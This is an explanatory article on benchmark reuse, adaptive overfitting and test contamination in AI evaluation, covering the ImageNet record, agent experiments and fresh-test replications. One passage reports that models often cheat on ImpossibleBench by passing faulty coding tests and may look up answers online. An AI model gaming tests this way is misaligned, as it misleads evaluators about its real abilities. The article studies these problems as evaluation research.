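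Arora and Zhang wrote such descriptions for two well-known ImageNet models and calculated, with 95% confidence, how high each model's true top-5 error rate could be. The top-5 measure allows five guesses per image.

| Model | Error on the test | Length of description | Upper limit on true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 4.49% | 426 to 1,032 bits | 7.39% to 9.49% |
| DenseNet-264 | 5.29% | 362 to 980 bits | 8.08% to 10.35% |

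The ranges come from different choices about how many bits to count for English text and whether the referee already knows the recipe for AlexNet, whose creators developed it on an earlier version of ImageNet.

These limits rule out extreme inflation of the scores, which the worst-case theory could not do. But they are too loose to show that the inflation was small, since they allow ResNet-152's true error to be about twice its test error. They are also little help in ranking the two models, which are only 0.8 points apart. The argument does explain why years of tuning might leave little information about the test set in a model, since most of what researchers learned from thousands of scores never made it into the final recipe.

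### AI agents as test subjects

Human researchers cannot forget what they learned from a test, which makes these explanations hard to check. AI agents can start afresh. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, used agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus model to do machine learning research on eight datasets. The tasks were to:

- predict income from census records;
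- classify synthetic gene data;
- judge the sentiment of film reviews;
- label CIFAR-10 images;
- label ImageNet images;
- remove noise from images, as an image generator does;
- predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer;
- predict text from Wikipedia.

For each task, an "explorer" agent repeatedly changed a training program, trained a model and received the model's score on a validation set. The agent could not see the validation examples. Bertran and colleagues estimated true accuracy on a separate holdout set that no agent could use. Some explorers went through several hundred rounds, yet their models' validation and holdout scores stayed close on all eight datasets.

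Whenever an explorer set a new record, another agent summarised its recipe in at most 32 tokens. A fresh "reproducer" agent received only this summary and the training data, without the validation set or the explorer's code, and was told not to tune anything. It came within 5% of the explorer's validation score, or beat it, for 38 of the 41 records. The three failures were two records on ImageNet and one on CIFAR-10. With a limit of 64 tokens, the total was also 38.

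In a separate test, Bertran and colleagues shortened the recipe for a language model that differed from the default in about 30 ways. Reproducers given a 16-token summary still matched the original. An eight-token summary left out details such as the batch size (how much data the model sees per training step), and performance fell sharply.

The 5% criterion is easy to meet on some tasks. Reproducers given a blank summary scored 91.1% on film reviews and 79.2% on income, against about 94% and 82% for the best models that explorers found in a related experiment. Both scores would have counted as a match or come very close. The formal guarantee from a 32-token message is also weak. With 100,000 possible tokens and 5,000 validation examples, it allows an error of about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation is too pessimistic, because it treats every string of tokens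 as equally likely, when real summaries use a small vocabulary of standard machine learning terms.

#### One bit of feedback

Bertran and colleagues also tested the idea behind the Ladder. They repeated the research with explorers that were told only whether each model had beaten the previous best. On the holdout sets of all eight tasks, these explorers did as well as or slightly better than those that saw full scores. These agents, at least, did not need the exact scores of failed attempts to make progress.

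This experiment gives a stronger guarantee because the possible histories are easy to count. With at most 50 attempts and seven records, there are about 14 million ways to reach the seventh record. The error bound grows only with the logarithm of that count, so on 5,000 examples it is only 4.7 points. A sharper calculation for the five classification tasks gave margins of about 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the actual gaps between validation and holdout scores were 0 to 1.9 points.

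#### Agents told to win at all costs

As a control, Bertran and colleagues tried to make the agents overfit. They told explorers that their only objective was to maximise the validation score, and let them read the validation examples and answers. On several tasks they also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels. For example, they cut the CIFAR-10 set from 5,000 images to 200, with 10% of the labels wrong.

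At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. Reproducers with 128-token summaries failed to match the validation score at every one of those 38 checkpoints and at six of the other 64. So the test of short recipes can fail when the validation score is inflated, which makes the earlier successes more convincing.

The overfitting came mainly from training on the validation examples, which is contamination and not adaptive overfitting. The control also changed the instructions, the access and often the data at the same time, so it does not show whether an agent under strong pressure to raise its score would overfit if it could see only scores.

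The agents also knew a great deal about these public datasets before they started. Claude had already learned from decades of published research which methods do well on such tests. One successful CIFAR-10 summary mentions "BatchNorm" without explanation, but Arora and Zhang's sleeping referee would need the technique explained. For most of the tasks, Bertran and colleagues made the validation and holdout sets by splitting the usual test examples at random, so any inflation from that earlier research would affect both sets. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the agents' own tuning did little harm, but it cannot measure what the field had already learned from the same tests. Bertran and colleagues also say that Claude may have memorised some validation data, and suggest repeating the experiment with datasets created after its training.

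### The conditions behind each explanation

All of these explanations assume that developers and their models learn about the test answers only through scores. If the answers enter the training data, they can raise a model's score no matter how carefully its developer responds to the leaderboard. The guarantees also depend on a large test. For 1,000 models chosen in advance, the margin of 2.3 points on 10,000 questions grows to 18 points on HumanEval's 164 questions.

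Each explanation also depends on its own condition. The mild record would carry over to frontier models for the same reasons only if they met these conditions too.

| Explanation | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Developers respond only to new records | They ignore small changes in score, and there are few separate records to chase. |
| Models make the same mistakes | The models that developers compare, and those they would have built after different scores, mostly succeed and fail on the same questions. |
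| Questions have many possible answers | Several answers remain plausible on the hard questions even after a good model has narrowed them down. |
| Successful recipes are short | A short description is enough to rebuild the model, for a reader who has learned nothing from the test and using training data that nobody chose with the test in mind. |

A benchmark may not need all four conditions. Yes/no questions can still give reliable scores if developers respond only to clear improvements, and a field with very different models may still use short recipes. Mania and colleagues expect that several explanations work together, but no study has measured how much each contributed to the record on ImageNet. We therefore cannot say how much protection would remain if one condition failed.

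## Three answers to whether the record carries over

To get from the old image benchmarks to frontier models, one needs an argument with three premises:

1. Developers reused the old test sets heavily, and this did little harm.
2. It did little harm because certain conditions held. For example, developers responded only to clear improvements, and successful recipes were short.
3. The same conditions hold for frontier models.

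If all three are true, adaptive overfitting from reusing today's benchmarks should do little harm too. But trusting a frontier model's score also requires assuming that nothing else, such as test answers in the training data, inflates it much. On ImageNet that assumption was fairly safe, because researchers usually trained on the same set of training photographs.

Hardly anyone disputes that reuse did little harm on the old benchmarks, but it was never obvious how far the finding extends. Roelofs and colleagues ran their Kaggle study partly because it was unclear whether the ImageNet result depended on the subject, the type of model or the habits of the researchers. Their study covered many more subjects, but Kaggle, like ImageNet, normally gives every entrant the same training data.

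People's answers fall roughly into three groups:

| Premise | The record largely carries over | Rankings can carry over, scores cannot | The record is the wrong precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse did little harm on the old benchmarks | Yes | Yes, for rankings | Yes, or no opinion |
| Known conditions explain why | Yes | Yes, but they held by luck | Rarely disputed |
| The conditions hold for frontier models | Largely | Not without adjustment | No |
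| Nothing else inflates scores much | Yes, apart from outright cheating | No | No |

### The case that the record largely carries over

Different people have made two separate arguments for this position. The first is that the old explanations still apply. Bertran and colleagues conclude from their experiments with AI research agents that "successful strategies occupy a low-complexity region of strategy space", as Arora and Zhang had suggested for human researchers. If so, even an agent that tunes a model through hundreds of rounds learns little about the particular test questions.

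An agent that remembered the validation data from its own training could get around this protection. Bertran and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that this happened. The agents improved over many rounds instead of starting with their best model. The fresh agents also did worse when their summaries were very short, which would not have happened if they could reconstruct the strategy from memory.

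However, these experiments scored models that the agents had trained on data the researchers supplied. On a frontier benchmark, the large language model itself answers the questions, after training on data that outsiders cannot inspect. The experiments therefore support the claim that tuning does little harm, but they provide little evidence about the other ways a frontier model's score could rise.

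The other support is that AI has visibly improved outside benchmarks. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research group Epoch AI, makes this case in its podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, where he describes the present as almost "a golden age of benchmarking". He starts with a modest claim about GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts wrote and tested on one another. A model that does well on GPQA, he says, can answer other self-contained questions of that kind, "short of abject cheating, training on test". GPQA was not designed to measure whether a model can do a scientist's job.

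Burnham then notes that as scores rose, coding agents became useful on many tasks that don't closely resemble the benchmark tasks, and AI companies' revenue grew. He also mentions an older test, the Winograd schemas, in which a model has to work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to. In "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", for example, "it" is the trophy. Burnham thinks models' success on this test was a meaningful sign that people would soon be able to talk to computers, even though those models didn't immediately transform the world.

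His colleague Tom Adamczewski is less satisfied. If someone had told him in 2020 that AI would answer half of GPQA's questions correctly, he would have predicted much larger economic effects than those that followed. He thinks there may be a lasting "benchmark-reality gap", because long, messy real-world tasks are hard to turn into a test.

This gap is different from overfitting. A model might correctly answer half of all possible GPQA-style questions and still be little help in a laboratory, so Adamczewski's surprise does not show that the scores were inflated. Burnham's evidence has a similar limit, because models could have become far more useful even if every published score was ten points too high.

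Burnham also concedes that coding agents may work so well on unfamiliar tasks because companies are "behind the scenes shoving a lot more tasks than we see" into training. In that case, benchmark scores and practical usefulness would rise together mainly because of the extra training tasks, rather than the conditions that protected ImageNet.

### The case that rankings can carry over but scores cannot

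Moritz Hardt helped establish much of the old record. He co-wrote the Kaggle and ImageNot studies and three of the proposed explanations: responding only to new best scores, similar mistakes, and many possible answers. Yet he doesn't think the field can simply rely on that record.

The abstract of Hardt's book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), lists the standard complaints that benchmarks encourage narrow research and gaming, and that a high score can give a misleading picture of what a model can do. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute, Hardt accepts a similar list in full, but says benchmarks still drove much progress, which he attributes to their reliable rankings.

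Hardt writes that the field got away with neglecting method "mostly by sheer luck", and that "we might not be as lucky this time". He has spent years explaining the record, so he presumably means that the right conditions held without anyone arranging them. Quanta Magazine's interview with him, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), summarises his view of AI benchmarking as "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

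His essay describes three changes since the ImageNet era.

#### Unequal preparation

One language model may outscore another only because it has trained on more material like the test. Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same extra training on examples of the task before comparing them.

Suppose model A scores 70% and model B scores 74%. After both are trained on the same practice material, A scores 80% and B scores 77%. B led at first because it was better prepared, but A is stronger when their preparation is equal. The adjusted scores are useful for ranking the models, but they don't measure the accuracy a user would get from either model as released. The method also requires permission to train the models, which outsiders often lack for the most capable ones.

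#### Many tasks in one ranking

Hardt compares a ranking that combines many tasks to an election in which the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine votes, has no perfect method. Hardt says that the more varied the tasks, the more sensitive the ranking is to changes that should not affect it.

An invented example shows how adding a weaker model can reverse the order of two others. Model A beats model B on three of five tasks, and B beats A on the other two. Ranked by average place, A leads with 1.4 to B's 1.6. We then add a weaker model, C, which comes last on the first three tasks but finishes between B and A on the other two. A's average place becomes 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads.

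| | Three tasks | Two tasks | Average place without C | Average place with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1st | Last | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Model B | 2nd | 1st | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Model C | 3rd | 2nd | – | 2.6 |

B now leads, although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging the raw accuracies would prevent this reversal, but it would give the most influence to the tasks on which the models' scores vary most.

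Allouah and Duchi raise a separate problem with multi-task benchmarks. Responding only to new records protects a test less well when there are many kinds of record to set. In the worst case, the number of criteria needed to destroy the protection grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. They conclude that the reassuring experience with single scores "need not carry over to multi-criteria evaluation", but leave open how often ordinary model development runs into this problem.

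#### Answers that people cannot mark

The third change is that people are struggling to grade the best models' answers. Developers can use another model as the judge, but such judges favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct for this with a small set of human judgments. But according to Hardt, when the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number of human judgments would. An evaluator with 500 human judgments could do no better than one with 1,000 and no AI judge.

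Giving every model the same practice can also ease the problem of combining tasks, because equally prepared models tend to rank in much the same order on different benchmarks. But it does not help people grade answers they cannot judge, so Hardt's case for trusting rankings is strongest where a test has a reliable answer key, as ImageNet did.

### The case that the record is the wrong precedent

Other critics think the old debate about reuse misses the main problem. In their view, frontier scores rise for reasons that would exist even if each developer used a test only once.

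One reason the record might not carry over is that test questions enter the training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that base models, which have gone through pre-training but not post-training, can reproduce complete benchmark questions and their reference answers. The explanations for ImageNet's mild record don't cover this because they concern only what developers learn from scores.

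Developers can also train on tasks that resemble the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* suggests that frontier models may be overfitting to particular benchmarks in this way, even where no test question has leaked. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) writes, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard," where hill-climbing means raising a chosen score.

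In his lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, Lambert describes the week in February 2026 when Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex both came out. The differences between their headline scores were tiny and "settled nothing about which model to use". People found the important differences by working with the models, especially on long tasks. This example shows that the scores were little help in choosing between the two models, but it doesn't show that they were inflated.

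A model can also find shortcuts during the test. In *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, Ehud Reiter cites ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks with faulty tests that a model can pass only by cheating. He reports that models often pass them. Models with internet access may also look up the answers to other tests. Reiter thinks companies have little reason to prevent this, because good results raise their valuations and academic criticism does not lower them. He writes that the incentive is "to do whatever it takes to show good performance". He would rather run experiments on whether AI helps people in their actual work.

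A company announcing a new model can also highlight the tests on which the model looks best, whereas ImageNet researchers all competed on the same task. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek observe in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (2026) that press releases and company blog posts have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers as the place where developers establish how good their models are.

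Ben Recht, who led the ImageNet replication, also sees a break with the past. In *Benchmarking Culture* (2026), he credits shared datasets and open competition with the rise of neural networks and the success of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. But he thinks general-purpose AI is now a consumer product that people will judge by whether they pay for it, and that no leaderboard will help them make that judgment.

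These critics have identified several ways for scores to mislead, but we can't infer the size of the inflation from a motive or an opportunity. The effect of training on benchmark-like tasks is especially hard to judge. If training on thousands of programming exercises makes a model better at programming in general, its higher score is partly or wholly deserved.

### Accepting the record and still asking for new tests

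In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley and colleagues (2025) agree that benchmark reuse did surprisingly little harm in the past, but they still distrust public benchmarks. They consider leakage the most important danger in testing generative AI and want models to face new tasks, which they favour providing through competitions. They work at Kaggle, which runs competitions as its business and supplied much of the evidence that reuse did little harm.

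They regard a test as leaked once anyone has put its data online or sent it to a model. Outsiders normally test a private model by sending the questions to its developer's servers, so by this strict standard a test is fresh only the first time it is used this way.

ImageNet's validation images would have failed the same standard from the day they went online, yet the results held up. Both facts are consistent with Sculley and colleagues' position. Image researchers downloaded a separate training set, so publishing test answers was a much smaller risk than it is now that frontier developers collect much of their training data from the web.

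### Questions that evidence could answer

The three positions lead to different expectations about what researchers should find:

- **How far do frontier models' scores fall on new questions of the same kind and difficulty, and does the order of the models change?** Burnham's view implies small falls where nobody has cheated. Hardt's allows large ones, and expects a stable order only if the models have prepared equally.
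- **Do models do better on questions that were public before their training than on equally hard questions written afterwards?** A large difference would suggest that contamination matters in practice.
- **After every model has had the same practice, how much of the newer models' lead remains?** If most of it disappears, much of the apparent progress came from preparation for the test.
- **Does training on benchmark-like tasks also improve performance on work that looks different?** Burnham's case depends heavily on the answer.
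- **How many versions of a model does a developer score on the same test, and does it act on differences that could be due to chance?** The more it does so, the less the old explanations apply.
- **Do models improve more on the benchmarks that their developers advertise than on similar ones that they don't?**
- **Do hidden tests give different results from public ones?** *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), which analyses 60 language-model benchmarks, finds that keeping the test set private has little effect on saturation, the point at which a benchmark no longer reliably separates the best models. This could mean that leaked answers were not the main reason scores rose, or that developers can train for a hidden test almost as well as for a public one.

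## How frontier models score on fresh versions of old tests

GSM8K is a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems that OpenAI released in 2021, and it became a standard test of reasoning in language models. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) repeated the ImageNet experiment on it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They commissioned 1,205 new problems of the same kind, called GSM1k, and compared models' scores on the two sets.

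### New arithmetic problems

Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed about the same number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem where their answer differed from the intended one. Because models make more mistakes with large numbers, the team also removed problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's. The team kept 1,205 of the 2,108 drafts.

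The ImageNet replication had turned out to be harder than its creators intended, so the difficulty of the new problems matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues checked it in three ways:

- They showed people four GSM8K problems and one new one, and paid them for spotting the new one. People succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.1 from GSM8K and 4.4 from GSM1k.
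- Two models trained only on data from before GSM8K existed, GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, scored about the same on both sets. Both are weak models, though, so a modest difference in difficulty would barely affect their scores.

The new problems therefore seem to be no harder than the old ones, and perhaps slightly easier, yet the worst models scored 8 points lower on them. For a model that is right 80% of the time, chance alone could produce a difference of about three points between two sets of this size. Chance therefore doesn't explain an 8-point drop, but it could explain a 2-point drop in a single model. The pattern across related models is more convincing. Almost every version of Microsoft's Phi and of the French company Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k. The GPT, Gemini and Claude models lost little or nothing, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems.

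These losses were unequal, unlike those on ImageNet, where every model lost a similar amount. Two models with the same score on the old test could end up 8 points apart on GSM1k. Zhang and colleagues also tested several little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard, and many did substantially worse on the new problems, so a developer choosing from that leaderboard could easily have picked the wrong model.

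The progress was still largely real. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but solved more than half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size.

#### Models that could reproduce the old questions

A model usually assigns a higher probability to the exact wording of a question it has trained on. Zhang and colleagues measured this probability for the GSM8K test questions and compared it with how far each model's score dropped on the fresh version. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.36, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the models in exactly the same order. This suggests that some models had partly memorised the test.

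Memorisation leaves much of the variation in the drops unexplained. The models with the highest and the lowest probabilities were two versions of the same Mistral model, and their drops were similar. Math-Shepherd, a model trained with rewards for correct reasoning steps, had one of the largest drops but a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had high probabilities and almost no drop. Their public training data contain a few GSM8K questions, which evidently did little to inflate their scores.

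Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on similar problems or picked the final version of a model by its benchmark score. Picking by score is adaptive overfitting, but researchers cannot use a drop in score to distinguish its effect from those of the other causes, because a fresh test removes all these effects at once.

#### Little room for inflation at the top

The frontier models may have done well because their developers were more careful to remove test questions from the training data, or because the models could solve the problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues favour the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model whose score did not drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for its largest model alone.

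If they are right, the GSM1k result is less reassuring than it looks. Memorising answers raises a model's score only on questions it would otherwise get wrong. By mid-2024 the best models scored above 95% on GSM8K, and a model whose true accuracy is 95% can gain at most five points from memorising the whole test. The same model could gain far more on a harder test, so we can learn little from GSM1k about the benchmarks on which frontier models still make many mistakes.

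### Contest problems with new numbers

New problems at the level of a mathematics contest are expensive to write by hand. *VeRA* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn each old problem into a small program. In the paper's simplest example, Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob. The program replaces the names and numbers with blanks, draws new values for them, and computes the new answer by subtraction. It must also give the right answer for the original values. It can then produce any number of fresh versions.

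Cheng and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These were leading models in 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. The problems came from GSM8K, the 2024 and 2025 AIME, and Beyond-AIME. AIME is an American contest for strong high-school students. The Beyond-AIME problems are at least as hard as the hardest in AIME and have circulated much less.

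| Source | Difficulty for these models | Circulation | Change in average accuracy on fresh versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Easy | Very wide | +0.4 points |
| Beyond-AIME | Hard | Limited | Almost none |
| AIME 2025 | Hard | Wide, but for less time | About half the AIME 2024 drop |
| AIME 2024 | Hard | Wide | −14.2 points |

On AIME 2024, average accuracy fell from 84.5% to 70.3% on the fresh versions, and all 16 models scored lower. This 14.2-point drop is much larger than the few points of inflation that ImageNet's reuse could have caused. The pattern across the four sources is what we would expect if familiarity raised scores only on problems that were both public and hard. Frontier models again lost nothing on grade-school arithmetic, which fits the earlier GSM1k result.

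The main alternative explanation is that the new numbers made the AIME problems harder. Contest writers choose their numbers carefully, and a shortcut that works for the original values may fail for others. Cheng and colleagues give examples in which a model solves the original problem but fails the new version by reusing a step that no longer applies. A model that had memorised the old solution would make this mistake, but so might a model that had never seen the problem, if the new version contains a trap that the original lacks.

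The Beyond-AIME results are good evidence against this alternative, because the same procedure produced new versions of those problems that were no harder for the models on average. Expert mathematicians and scientists also solved every new AIME and Beyond-AIME problem and confirmed that the new versions require the same calculation as the originals. The versions could still differ in difficulty, however, and the AIME 2024 result rests on only 30 original problems with two new versions each. If every model had failed ten of the 60 new versions and scored the same as before on the other 50, average accuracy would have fallen by the same 14 points.

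The margins of error in *VeRA* do not cover this possibility, because they measure how much the drop varies between models and treat the problems as fixed. If sixteen models all fail the same awkward problem, that is very little evidence about AIME problems in general. The smaller drop on AIME 2025 has the same weakness, because it also comes from comparing one set of 30 problems with another.

Familiarity with the original problems is still the most likely explanation for most of the drop. But the models solved about 70% of contest problems whose exact numbers were new to them, so most of their AIME performance reflected real ability.

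### Rewriting questions that no model had seen

One way to check such results is to rewrite questions that were never public. If scores fall on those too, rewriting by itself lowers scores. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) provide this check in *Humanity's First Exam*, although they designed their benchmark to test how consistently models answer easy questions.

The benchmark has 136 groups of four questions. Each group consists of a new question and three variants with, for example, different names, a different order of clauses or a different layout. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and another asks for the colours of certain letters in a neon sign. The researchers asked each of 18 models every question six times. From the results they calculated how often a model would be right on a single try, and how often on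 all of 16 tries, four at each question in a group.

| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models average about 97% on one try and 86% when they must answer correctly on all 16 tries. Most of that drop comes from the stricter standard, though it resembles the drop *VeRA* measured. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The top models do better because their mistakes are concentrated on a few questions. People who checked the new questions without tools got 91% right on one try, and they weren't tested on 16.

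The comparison between the new questions and their variants is more useful here. Among the top 12 models, the share of questions a model would get right four times out of four differed by at most 4.5 points between the new questions and the variants. For Gemini 4 Carbon, it was 95.6% on the new questions and 93.2% on the variants. Rewording an unfamiliar question therefore has only a small effect on average, which supports the view that *VeRA*'s 14-point drop came mainly from familiarity. This support is indirect because the questions are easy, many are about pictures, and the researchers kept only questions and variants that at least one of several earlier models had failed.

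Kelly and colleagues also found that an apparently harmless change can occasionally make a question much harder. In one group of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which had 78 wrong answers in 108 tries. The other three questions had 11 wrong answers in total. Human reviewers had judged that all four followed the same logic and had clear answers. Because many models from different companies failed the same variant, memorisation of the other three questions is unlikely to be the cause. A few such cases hardly affect the average over 544 questions, but they could matter a great deal among AIME's 60 new versions.

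### Altered coding tasks

MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, applies the same idea to programming. They took 89 tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and changed either the instructions or the starting code, then updated the correct solutions and automatic tests to match. One change required lowercase filenames. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, changes this small sharply reduced the scores of many coding agents.

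*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also presents a replication with two models from Chinese developers:

| Model | Original 89 tasks | Altered 89 tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |

Chance is unlikely to explain either drop. Even if the altered tasks were an unrelated set of 89, the margin of error on each difference would be about 12 or 13 points. The true margin is smaller, because each altered task closely resembles an original and the models attempted every task more than once.

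It is less clear whether the altered tasks are harder. An extra requirement gives a model one more way to fail, and a coding task normally counts as failed if any requirement is unmet. The formula that explained the CIFAR-10 results assumes that every new question is harder by the same amount. If the extra difficulty accounts for all of DeepSeek's drop, the formula predicts that Kimi would score 72.7% on the altered tasks. Kimi scored 68.0%, but the standard error on 89 tasks is about five points, so the results fit a harder test about as well as they fit inflated scores.

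Two models are also too few to answer the other questions that the ImageNet study settled. Kimi stayed ahead, though its lead shrank from 8 points to 5.5. One pair keeping its order is weak evidence that a whole ranking would. Kimi also lost slightly more than the weaker model, but the difference is well within what chance could produce. The replication includes no older models, so it cannot show whether losses have grown over time. It also provides no direct evidence about models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose training data and methods may be quite different.

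A very useful and inexpensive check would be to test a reasonably capable model trained only on data from before DeepSWE's release. If it also lost 14 points on the altered tasks, the alterations must have made them harder. If it lost nothing, the newer models' drops would be much stronger evidence of inflation. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B served this purpose for GSM1k, but they were too weak to be very informative.

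Epoch AI describes DeepSWE's 113 tasks as original work across 91 open-source projects, and says the creators never added the solutions to the projects' public code. If so, a model could not have learned the answers from that code. If familiarity inflated the scores, models more likely gained it from the benchmark's own material or from training on similar tasks.

### New versions that are harder by design

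Developers and test makers often replace an old benchmark with a harder one instead of making a fresh version of it. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026), for example, recommends that developers switch to another coding benchmark, partly because tasks had leaked. Scores usually fall after such a switch, but the drop reflects both less prior exposure to the new tasks and their greater difficulty.

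Making problems harder can by itself lower scores a lot. Cheng and colleagues also wrote deliberately harder versions of 14 AIME 2024 problems, and average accuracy fell from 84.9% to 58.6%. *BenchEvolver* (2026) uses AI models to rewrite programming problems into harder ones, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had consistently lower success rates on the new problems. Because the new problems were harder, neither drop measures how much the original scores were inflated.

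The change in ranking can be more informative than the drop in scores. In *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, compares six models on the old and new versions of its coding benchmark. Correct solutions to the new tasks change 67% more files and 89% more lines of code on average.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 points |
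| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 points |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 points |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 points |

The top two models kept their places, and SWE-2 fell from third to last. The original bottom three stayed in the same order relative to one another. The gap between first and last grew from about 8 points to 22, so the new version separates these models far better than the old one.

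The drops are too unequal to come from a uniformly harder test. By the earlier formula, an increase in difficulty that lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score from 54.6% to 45.5% should have lowered SWE-2's to about 41%, but SWE-2 scored 24%. The formula fits less well here because FrontierCode awards partial credit, but that alone can't explain such a large difference. The four models with the largest drops may have been better prepared for tasks like the old ones, or they may be worse at large changes to code or at the security and performance work that Cognition added. Testing the models on fresh tasks of the old size and type would distinguish these explanations.

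Some other fresh tests differ so much from the old ones that their results are even harder to interpret. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) gave models 80 programming problems. The best score was 100% in Python, but no model scored above 11% in any of the obscure languages tested, such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. The models were certainly less familiar with these languages, because very little public code is written in them. But their inventors also made them awkward on purpose, and a skilled human programmer would struggle with them too.

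Liang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat On Evaluation?*, create a new test every six months from recent scientific papers. A model has to put shuffled sentences back in order, fill in missing ones or choose the passage that comes next. They then measure overestimation by comparing a model's public score $P$ with its score $C$ on the new test in the same field:

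$$\frac{2(P-C)}{P+C}$$

A model that scores 80% on public mathematics problems and 40% on reordering sentences from mathematics papers would get 0.67, which counts as substantial overestimation. It would get the same result if it had never seen the public test questions and was simply better at solving equations than at guessing the order of sentences in a paragraph.

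## Test questions and answers in the training data

Models scored lower on GSM1k and MaxxBench than on older tests, but the drop alone could not show whether the models had memorised answers to the older tests or their developers had tuned them to score well on those tests. This matters because the explanations for ImageNet's mild record cover only tuning.

### Nine bits or a thousand

Unlike adaptive overfitting, which requires a developer to act on test scores, memorisation can inflate a model's results even if the developer never looks at a score. This can happen when a web crawl picks up a page of test questions with their answers.

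The two routes carry very different amounts of information. Take a test of 500 questions with four options each. The score can take 501 values, and the answer to each question can take four, so

$$\text{one score: } \log_2 501 \approx 9 \text{ bits} \qquad \text{all the answers: } 500 \times \log_2 4 = 1{,}000 \text{ bits}$$

where one bit is enough to settle a yes/no question. Nine bits is the most that a score can convey. Even a perfectly efficient attacker would need at least 112 scores to work out all the answers, and known attacks need far more. One leaked file gives away everything.

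Arora and Zhang's limit on inflation is about $\sqrt{b/n}$ for $b$ bits and $n$ questions. With 500 questions, the limit is roughly 13 percentage points for nine bits, but for 1,000 bits it is more than 100 points, which is larger than any possible inflation.

A larger test helps protect against tuning to its scores, but not against leaked answers. With 10,000 questions, a score still conveys only about 13 bits, while the answers contain 20,000 bits. A model that has memorised all the answers scores 100% however large the test is.

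| | Adaptive overfitting | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Developers choose models by their test scores | Test questions or answers enter the training data |
| Signs | Heavily tuned models lose more on fresh questions, but their answers look normal | The model can reproduce test material, or does better on leaked questions than on equally hard new ones |
| Remedies | Larger tests, and fewer or less detailed scores | Filtering the training data, and keeping the questions and answers private |

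### Base models that recite the test

Researchers usually test a base model by showing it a few solved examples and then a new question. The model continues the text with an answer, and the software stops it there. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes how a base model that isn't stopped goes on to write another question in the same style. If that question is a real one from the test and wasn't in the prompt, the test was almost certainly in the model's training data.

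In one run, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered a HumanEval programming problem and then wrote out the next four problems in their original order, with the official solutions. It also reproduced a typo, "examble". In another run, it answered a question from OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, and 14 of the next 15 questions it wrote matched the test completely.

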